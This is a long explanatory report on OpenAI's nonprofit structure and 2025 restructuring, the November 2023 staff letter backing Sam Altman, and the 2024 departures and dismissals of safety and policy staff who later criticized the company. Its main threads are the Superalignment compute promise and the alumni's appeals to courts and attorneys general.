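# How former OpenAI safety staff became an organized group of critics, from 2024 onward

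## OpenAI's structure, its safety teams and the people who left

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and still has a charity at the top of its structure. From 2024, a small number of former employees, many of them from the safety and policy teams, began to criticize the company together in public. They signed open letters, filed a brief in a lawsuit, appealed to two state attorneys general and testified under oath. Most of their objections concerned how freely staff could talk about the risks of AI and whether the charity would keep its power over the business. Understanding either dispute requires knowing how OpenAI is structured and how it pays people.

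### The charity and the company beneath it

OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before Google did. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's later restructuring, the founders thought a company that answered to shareholders should not own such a powerful technology. So they set up a charity, whose stated purpose is that AGI should benefit all of humanity rather than serve anyone's private gain.

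Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, which was not enough. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers attributed the shortfall to the price of computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

The board responded in 2019 by creating a for-profit company under the charity. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit and anything above that belonged to the charity. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. The charity's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.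 Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came before their own financial interests.

In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. The Charter also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would judge which projects qualify and settle the details case by case, which leaves it a good deal of discretion. However, the company's operating agreement, quoted in a follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain, puts the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles ahead of any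 obligation to make a profit.

The board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023, it removed Altman as chief executive and director and took away Brockman's board seat. Altman came back within days, after nearly all of the staff had sided with him. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss him but could not enforce their decision against the staff's opposition. OpenAI then added five independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

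In December 2024, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* proposed a second redesign, which would turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the interests of shareholders. OpenAI said that investors wanted conventional equity. Under the plan, the new corporation would have run the business by itself, and the nonprofit would have kept shares and spent its money on work in health care, education and science. In May 2025, OpenAI changed the plan and said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

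The company completed the restructuring, which removed the profit caps, on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake of 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them.

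The extent of the Foundation's control is open to argument because the two boards have nearly the same members. At the closing, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee. A second director was to give up the company seat within a year. In a November assessment, the organizers of Not for Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. They gave most credit to three terms. The company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation has approval rights over those decisions and can halt the release of a model. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, though others can also dismiss them.

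OpenAI has also changed the wording of its commitments. Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) that the company had dropped "safely" from its mission statement. Altman left the Charter's promise to stop and assist out of the five principles he set out for the company in *Our principles* (2026). He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before it goes further. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026.

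### What the safety and policy teams did

In 2019 OpenAI had around 100 employees in three areas, which it described as capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety (making sure the systems are aligned with human values) and policy (making sure the systems are governed appropriately). Safety researchers look for ways to make a model do what its makers intend, and test it for dangerous abilities before release. Policy staff study misuse, the effects on society and the rules that might be needed.

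Two later teams come up often in the story of the alumni. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling AI more capable than people. The AGI Readiness team studied how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. OpenAI dissolved both in 2024. Not for Private Gain also accuses the company of breaking a promise to give 20% of its computing resources to the team responsible for AGI's safety. Computing power was scarce inside the company, and product teams wanted it too. A safety researcher who asked for a share of it, or for a later release date, had little to appeal to besides the Charter.

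### Pay that staff could sell only now and then

OpenAI paid its employees a salary and equity. For years the equity took the form of "units", which Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. Employees earn such equity gradually, and the part they have already earned is called vested equity. OpenAI isn't traded on a stock exchange, so to sell their equity, staff have mostly had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for an outside investor to buy from them at a fixed price for a limited time. The sale that closed in February 2024, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, was originally due in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

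The terms of a later share sale show that OpenAI could favor current employees over former ones. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share to roughly 400 current and former employees, as Goldman reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (2024). Sellers had to have received their stock more than two years earlier, and each could sell at most $10 million. The eligible stock came to $2 billion, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion, so some people might not be able to sell all they wanted. OpenAI had decided in advance that former employees would bear any shortfall. They were assured of selling only $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to the full $10 million.

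These rules were looser than those for earlier sales, which, Goldman wrote, had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalized those who joined competitors. In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would take part on equal terms from then on, which is hard to reconcile with the order of preference six months later.

Someone who left in early 2024 could therefore be a millionaire on paper while the company decided when, and how much, that person could sell. The exit agreement that OpenAI asked leavers to sign added to the pressure by tying their stock to a promise not to criticize the company, a policy OpenAI dropped in May 2024, Quartz reported. The sums kept growing, and a sale in October 2025 let about 600 people sell up to $30 million each. Roughly 75 of them reached the limit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share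 Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Alumni who kept their equity had a financial interest in OpenAI's success even as they attacked its plans, which is relevant to claims about their motives from either side.

### Why two attorneys general have a say

Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company for neglecting their duties. A charity has no shareholders and exists to serve the public, so American law gives the state attorney general the job of protecting the public's interest in it. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI are Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds its charitable assets.

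*Not for Private Gain* based its case on this. It cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware ruling that the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its particular goals and protect its assets. It argued that directors who gave up control of the business would breach that duty even at a fair price, because no sum of money could buy the charity the same influence over AGI. It also argued that the public would lose protection, because if the charity no longer controlled the public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and mission, and they have a financial incentive to favor profit. In response to a different petition that raised related arguments, OpenAI's lawyers said that the charity had never diverted any assets and, after the May 2025 decision, was not giving up control.

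Outsiders have little power to enforce any of this. Musk asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta for relator status, which would have let him sue in the attorney general's name, but Bonta's office refused. For former employees with no board seat or legal claim of their own, the practical course was to persuade the officials.

The officials used their position. Jennings reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and then issued a Statement of No Objection. *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), from her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, says that OpenAI gave up its plan to remove the charity from oversight after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* quotes Bonta as saying that he had "secured concessions" to keep charitable assets in charitable use.

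### Letters, briefs and complaints

An open letter is the easiest of the alumni's tools to use, but also the easiest for its target to ignore. It can attract press coverage and shows how many people with inside experience are willing to put their names to a claim, but it cannot oblige anybody to answer. The April 2025 letter listed thirteen questions about the restructuring and asked the attorneys general to pursue them, because the signatories had no means of getting the answers on their own.

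An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, lets people who are not parties to a case present facts and arguments to the judge, normally with the judge's permission. When twelve former OpenAI employees wanted to comment on Musk's lawsuit against the company, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had to file a motion on their behalf, as Fortune (2025) reported. People who file an amicus brief cannot demand documents, settle the case or appeal, and they become associated with someone else's dispute, in this instance that of Musk, who owns a competing AI company. They also cannot control how others use their words. Within weeks, OpenAI's lawyers were quoting the twelve in the company's defence, as witnesses to how well the 2019 structure had worked.

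A whistleblower complaint usually goes confidentially to a public agency, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Unlike people who write letters, the agency can demand documents and question people under oath, and the law protects many complainants from retaliation. But the complaint generally has to allege that somebody broke the law, and a company that rushes its safety tests may not have broken any. The complainant also cannot make the agency act and may never learn what it did. An internal hotline like the one OpenAI set up after November 2023 is weaker still, because the report stays within the company.

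### What would make the alumni an organized group

Former employees can agree with one another without being organized. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees by the end of 2024, so it is no surprise that a dozen former ones would dislike its direction. They might also sign the same letter simply because they had worked together and left over the same events. Four signs would show that they were organized.

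The clearest sign of an organized group is repeated joint action, in which the same people, or a stable core of them, act together several times over months or years. One letter with thirteen names counts as only one occasion. A second sign is shared advisers. The same lawyer or advocacy group being involved in several actions suggests that somebody is coordinating them, or at least that former staff refer each other to the same advisers. Members of a group also make the same specific demands each time, whereas a loose set of critics may agree only that something is wrong. The sign hardest to observe from outside is a regular way for people who have just left OpenAI to hear from those who left before and join them. Without one, the group shrinks as its members move on to other work.

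Former staff could show only some of the marks of an organized group, and each to a different degree. If they shared a lawyer but had no shared demands, they would resemble several clients of the same legal clinic. A group with shared demands that didn't recruit would be more like a campaign that ends when its cause is over.

### Timeline

- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, then reinstates him after nearly all staff back him.
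- May 2024: OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team.
- May 2024: OpenAI drops the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former AI company staff publish the Right to Warn letter.
- October 2024: OpenAI dissolves the AGI Readiness team.
- December 2024: OpenAI announces its plan to become a public benefit corporation.
- 11 April 2025: Twelve alumni ask a federal judge for permission to file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit.
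- 23 April 2025: Ten alumni and more than 20 other signatories publish the Not for Private Gain letter.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI says that its nonprofit will keep control of the business.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring, and Delaware's attorney general issues a Statement of No Objection.
- 26 April 2026: Altman publishes new company principles that omit the promise to stop and assist.

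## The November 2023 staff letter that backed Sam Altman

In a November 2023 letter, staff who sided with Sam Altman told the directors of OpenAI's charity to resign and bring him back. At least one signatory was later among the twelve former employees who filed the April 2025 court brief defending that charity's control of the company.

### The dismissal and Microsoft's offer

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023) reproduces the statement. The only reason the board gave was that, after a review, it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no example. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay in his job, but he quit.

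Four directors remained. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the only one who worked at the company. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

At a staff meeting after the announcement, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript seen by The Information. Employees had already been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, and some suspected that this dispute was the real cause of the dismissal. McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. If those reports were right, staff were getting their account of events from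 the two men the board had removed, because the board was telling them almost nothing.

The directors explained their reasons more fully under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal.) Toner described a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had gathered the evidence over about a year. The board published none of this in November 2023, so most employees judged the dismissal without it.

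Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors about the dismissal either and called the episode "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. He feared that employees would leave in large numbers, and he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire the two men and much of the staff. It estimated that this could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar.

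On Sunday, Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had held the post for two days.

Microsoft's offer meant that employees who resigned together could keep working for Altman on the same projects instead of having to find new jobs, as someone who left alone would have. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the charity's mission, California Insider reported.

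### What the staff demanded

In the letter to the board, which DailyAI printed, staff claimed that their work on AI safety and governance "shapes global norms" and that the way the directors removed the two men had jeopardized it. They also objected to the replacement of Murati. Their most serious charge, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, was that the board had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

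The signatories took this as evidence that the directors were unfit. The directors' position is less outlandish than it sounds, because under the Charter the board's primary duty is to humanity, not the company. A director who believed that OpenAI had become dangerous could have reached that conclusion in good faith. But the directors had published no evidence of such danger, and employees could hardly be expected to accept the loss of their company on trust.

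The staff demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new "lead independent directors", and that Altman and Brockman return. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, for one of the new seats. If the board refused, they said they would leave "imminently" for the Microsoft subsidiary. The threat was a little softer than the headlines suggested, since the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit any of them to leaving.

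The staff wanted the old board to appoint new directors with the same powers, so the charity would still have controlled the company.

### From 500 signatures to 747

The number of signatures rose quickly on Monday 20 November. Early that day, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 500 of 770 employees, PYMNTS reported. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman's Shock Firing* put the count at roughly 650 of 700, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* put it at more than 737 of 770. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times, in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, that 747 of 770 had signed by the end of Monday.

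The reported figures differ partly because of timing and partly because they use different staff totals. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave "at least 725" signatories on Tuesday. By the highest count, 97% of the staff signed and 23 people did not.

Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and was now asking for his own removal from the board. *We will all quit unless Altman is reinstated, warn OpenAI staff* (Milmo and Montgomery) quoted his post on X: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him over the weekend to change sides. He explained in court in 2026, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*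 (Hemmadi, 2026) placed the reversal after Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat to quit. Sutskever did not disown his memo about Altman's lying, which is good evidence that a person could sign the letter and still not trust Altman.

At first the directors held firm and were prepared to find out whether employees would really leave. Thrive Capital, an investor, led an effort to get Altman back, and some venture capitalists looked into legal action against the board. Altman returned within days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board, according to Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*.

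The staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman and Brockman did not return to it. When he took over as chair, Taylor (2023) listed its members as himself, "Adam and Larry". He promised to stabilize the company, recruit more directors and improve governance. The charity kept its legal control.

### Why people signed

Loyalty was the most visible explanation at the time. Many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and one researcher wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, found signatories who said they could lose their work visas if they had to quit, and took this as a sign of how much loyalty Altman inspired. That conclusion is Carter's own. Someone who expected the board to give in, or Microsoft to take over the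 visa, could have signed without any special devotion to Altman.

There is better evidence for fear of collapse, because Sutskever gave it under oath as his reason for signing. The letter also increased this fear, because the company really was in danger once the first few hundred people had threatened to leave. Even a colleague who thought the board was right about Altman then had a reason to sign. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence of support for Altman than the early ones.

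Staff also had money at stake. An employee share sale at an $86 billion valuation was still pending, and investors were unlikely to pay that price if the staff had left for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes an anonymous employee who conceded to Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee who was still in touch with staff called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

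The first remark is a direct admission by someone who was there, while the former employee was passing on an impression. We can't tell from either remark how many people felt the same way. Other employees told Business Insider that they found Microsoft slow and bureaucratic and were relieved not to have to move there. Some would have preferred a different AI start-up, and they had offers to consider, since Salesforce's chief executive was publicly promising to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

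Social pressure is harder to measure, since people seldom volunteer that they signed something because everyone else had. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had refused to sign "despite pressure to do so". OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and told staff that he had leaked information. He says that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also gives this account.

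Outsiders have guessed that many people signed to avoid being listed among the few colleagues who didn't want Altman back. Aschenbrenner's account makes this more plausible, but it concerns events months after the letter and, as the commentator Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8*, is only his side of the story. It doesn't establish what 747 people feared that Monday.

### What later critics have said about signing

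Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and joined the April 2025 court brief, testified in May 2026 as a witness called by Musk's lawyers. She told the jury that she had signed the letter because she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to AI safety. She understood at the time that his return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial.

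The timing of Campbell's account weakens it. She gave it two and a half years later as a witness against Altman, when her signature on the letter was awkward, and saying she had signed it to put safety first made it less so. But she was under oath, and she also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, which didn't help the side that had called her. Her reasoning fits the situation she was in, since Microsoft's offer was real and the directors took the threat of a mass departure seriously. A message to a colleague from that weekend would be stronger evidence of what she was thinking.

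She also testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She had signed a letter demanding the old directors' resignation and then regretted losing their expertise, which is understandable if she saw the letter as a way to keep the company together.

Aschenbrenner made the opposite decision for reasons similar to hers. By Monday morning he too thought that the board should probably resign, because it had lost too much credibility with the staff. But he objected that the letter "didn't call for an independent board". This is not quite fair, since the staff did ask for two independent directors. However, they did not say who should fill the other seats or whether Altman and Brockman should get theirs back, so the two independent directors could easily have ended up in a minority. Aschenbrenner also named two senior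 colleagues who, by his account rather than theirs, had not signed.

One later critic signed the letter and another refused, and both thought the board's position had become untenable or too damaging to defend. Signing is therefore a poor guide to who later criticized OpenAI.

Fortune noted that most of the other eleven people behind the court brief had job titles in safety, alignment or policy. No comparable statement from them about the 2023 letter has surfaced, and some may have left OpenAI before it was written. The 97% signing rate among staff and the group's later actions are not enough to establish whether any of them signed.

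An anonymous letter appeared briefly on the software site GitHub the same week. Its writers claimed to have seen "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation" by Altman and Brockman during "our time at OpenAI", and Musk shared it on X. The board never received the letter, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. It may have been an early protest by alumni, but without names there is no way to tell whether the writers had ever worked at OpenAI.

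### From removing the directors to defending the charity

The 2023 letter targeted four board members, while the 2025 appeals opposed a change in who would control the company. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that the signatories of the April 2025 letter saw the planned restructuring as a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. A person could consistently support both efforts by wanting the board replaced but its powers kept.

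The board's strongest power was to fire the CEO, and the staff, with Microsoft's help, had made it reverse its use of that power. Taylor and his colleagues on the new board inherited the same legal power, but they knew what had happened to the last directors who used it. Any former employees who signed the letter in 2023 and appealed to officials in 2025 were asking those officials to protect an authority that the letter had helped to weaken.

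There is little sign that Campbell changed her mind about Altman. She did not tell the jury that she had once trusted him and then stopped. Sutskever likewise testified that he distrusted Altman before the dismissal and signed the letter for other reasons. Some of the other 745 signatories may well have changed their minds, but only their own statements could show it.

A difference in who was involved explains more. The 2025 appeals came from a few former employees, many of whom had worked on safety, and the staff as a whole did not turn from opposing the board to defending the charity. Twelve people would make up less than 2% of the 747 signatories even if all of them had signed. This does not fully explain it, though, because Campbell belongs to both groups.

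The most convincing explanation for Campbell's position is that she wanted much the same thing in 2023 and 2025 but faced a different threat. In 2023, the researchers could have moved to Microsoft, where the charity had no say, leaving it with full legal powers over an almost empty company. Under the December 2024 plan, the researchers would stay at OpenAI but the charity would lose control of it. Someone who wanted advanced AI to remain under a body with a duty to the public had reason to oppose both outcomes. This reading goes beyond Campbell's testimony, which addressed Microsoft's attitude to safety rather than the charity's legal powers. By 2025 she also knew that OpenAI had closed both of its long-term safety teams, including hers, which made it harder to believe that keeping the company together would be enough to protect the work.

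That explanation doesn't fit people who signed to protect their shares. In 2023, saving the company served both the mission and the staff's finances, but by April 2025 the two could conflict. Todor Markov, another of the twelve, told Fortune that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. He also had far fewer people alongside him than the employees in 2023, who risked very little by signing with 746 colleagues and a job offer from Microsoft.

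## The departures of 2024 and the reasons people gave

Many of the former employees who later appealed to courts and officials left OpenAI between February and November 2024. In the best-documented cases, some resigned because they no longer trusted the company's leaders, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks, and others left around the time it closed their team.

| Person | Left in 2024 | Work at OpenAI | Reason given |
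|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February | Superalignment | Companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe (said in September) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance and forecasting | Lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April | Superalignment | Dismissed: OpenAI alleged a leak, he blames a security memo |
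| Pavel Izmailov | April | Reasoning, earlier safety | Dismissed for an alleged leak |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | Made no public complaint at the time |
| Jan Leike | May | Co-head of Superalignment | Disagreed with the leadership over priorities |
| Gretchen Krueger | May | Policy research | Warned that tech companies can divide staff who raise concerns |
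| Carroll Wainwright | June | Alignment | Doubted that the nonprofit's board could control the business |
| Miles Brundage | October | Head of AGI Readiness | Wanted independence and time for other research |
| Steven Adler | November | Safety | Alarmed by the pace of AI development (said in January 2025) |
| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | Policy research, AGI Readiness | Saw no place for her work once the team had closed |

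### Resignations over trust

Saunders left first. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, puts him on the Superalignment team for three years. OpenAI had created that team only seven months before he left, so he must have spent most of that time on other work. AIWI takes his reasons for leaving from his Senate testimony in September 2024, seven months after he left, and his explanation may have become firmer by then.

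Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, he wrote that he had expected the company to put much more into safety research as its models improved, but that it "never made this pivot". He says he urged Altman to change course in 2023, and that Altman claimed to agree but did little. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives his fuller account. He was already thinking of leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and the removal of three directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI risks, because the communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what could appear.

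Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing is the stronger evidence, because it concerns the kind of work he and his colleagues did. He admitted that he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes, so his sense that Altman and Brockman were "consolidating power" is an impression. He could speak about both because he left without signing the exit agreement.

Krueger announced her departure on 22 May. She wrote that tech companies can weaken their critics by sowing "division among those raising concerns". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, read this as suggesting that OpenAI was setting its ethics, safety and governance teams against one another. But Krueger was writing about tech companies in general, and she pointed out that many people at OpenAI were still working on policy and ethics.

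Wainwright had spent almost three years on the alignment team. His faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned", according to AIWI, and he doubted that the board could make the for-profit company put the mission ahead of profits. Of the reasons in the table, his is closest to the argument of the later campaign for nonprofit control. The others mostly concerned the leadership, its priorities or the departing employee's own work.

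### The promise of 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the team's work. "Compute" means computing power, mostly time on specialized chips.

That wording covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's total with each new purchase of chips. It also left the timing open. One person familiar with the team said nobody had explained whether to expect, for example, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

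Even so, all of Kahn's half-dozen sources said OpenAI never came close. The company reviewed the team's compute budget every quarter, and the team could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. Senior managers routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

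Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their equity. Two members of the team said similar things under their own names. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep the commitment, which had helped it recruit many of the researchers.

In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that figure uses the same base as the promise, it is below the 5% a year that an equal spread would have given. OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, but it closed the team after ten months.

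The sources disagreed about when the shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short from the start. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage was there from the start, ordinary competition for chips explains more of it, and there is less reason to see it as punishment for Sutskever's vote against Altman.

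On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, which their letter described as 20% of its computing resources for AI safety research. Altman replied on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts across the whole of OpenAI. This promise is looser than the original because it could include testing products before release, which OpenAI would have to do anyway, while the Superalignment team was supposed to study systems that did not exist yet.

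### Leike's statement and the end of the Superalignment team

Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May 2024, the same week Sutskever left. He explained why on X the next day, in posts quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

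Leike was an executive describing work he had led, which made him harder to dismiss than an anonymous source. His disagreement with the company also dated back to at least 2023, when, according to Aschenbrenner, he was one of the two most senior people who refused to sign the staff letter supporting Altman. Yet Fortune (2024) reported that he ended by telling the colleagues he was leaving behind, "I am counting on you", and that he believed they could change the company's culture.

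News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out the same day, 17 May. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes wrote that OpenAI said it had moved them into its wider research arm so that they would no longer be isolated. Despite the headline, Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new arrangement would give safety enough priority.

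Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said their approach relied on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a move away from theoretical work on future systems. There is a reasonable case for that move, since researchers can learn things from a real model that they can't learn from an imagined one. Altman and Brockman didn't address Leike's complaint about computing power.

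### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April, a month before Leike left. The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, reported that the company accused both of leaking information, but the publication could not establish what information. It described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that the trouble started with a memo he wrote in 2023, in which he argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and research secrets. He said that after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him an official warning for it.

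The alleged leak was a document Aschenbrenner had written about the safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI, which he shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He says that this was normal at OpenAI, and that he had removed a sensitive reference first. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. It also objected to his conversations with outsiders about AI policy, and accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation because he hadn't remembered whom he had sent the document to. By his account, OpenAI told him that the earlier warning was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

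OpenAI denies that he lost his job because of the memo. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story. In a passage quoted by CryptoSlate, she added that OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined.

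The Times story was about a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. Executives told staff about the break-in that April, and Aschenbrenner joined the Superalignment team when it started in July. He told Patel that he wrote his memo a few weeks before the incident, which can't be right if he meant this break-in. If he meant a later one, OpenAI's reply was about the wrong incident.

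The rest is hard to settle from outside. The leak allegation could have triggered the response, and the old warning could have made it so severe. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, spoke to some colleagues who found him politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant, while another, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, admired how readily he took on neglected work. Aschenbrenner concedes that he could have been more diplomatic. He also says that OpenAI had promoted him only a few months earlier, so his manner had not held him back until then.

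### The closing of AGI Readiness

OpenAI closed its second long-term safety team, AGI Readiness, five months after the first, Superalignment. On 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, announced that he was leaving and that the company was splitting up the team. The two closures came about differently, though some coverage of Musk's trial conflates them. Superalignment had lost both its heads and had been short of computing power, whereas Brundage gave no such dispute as his reason for leaving.

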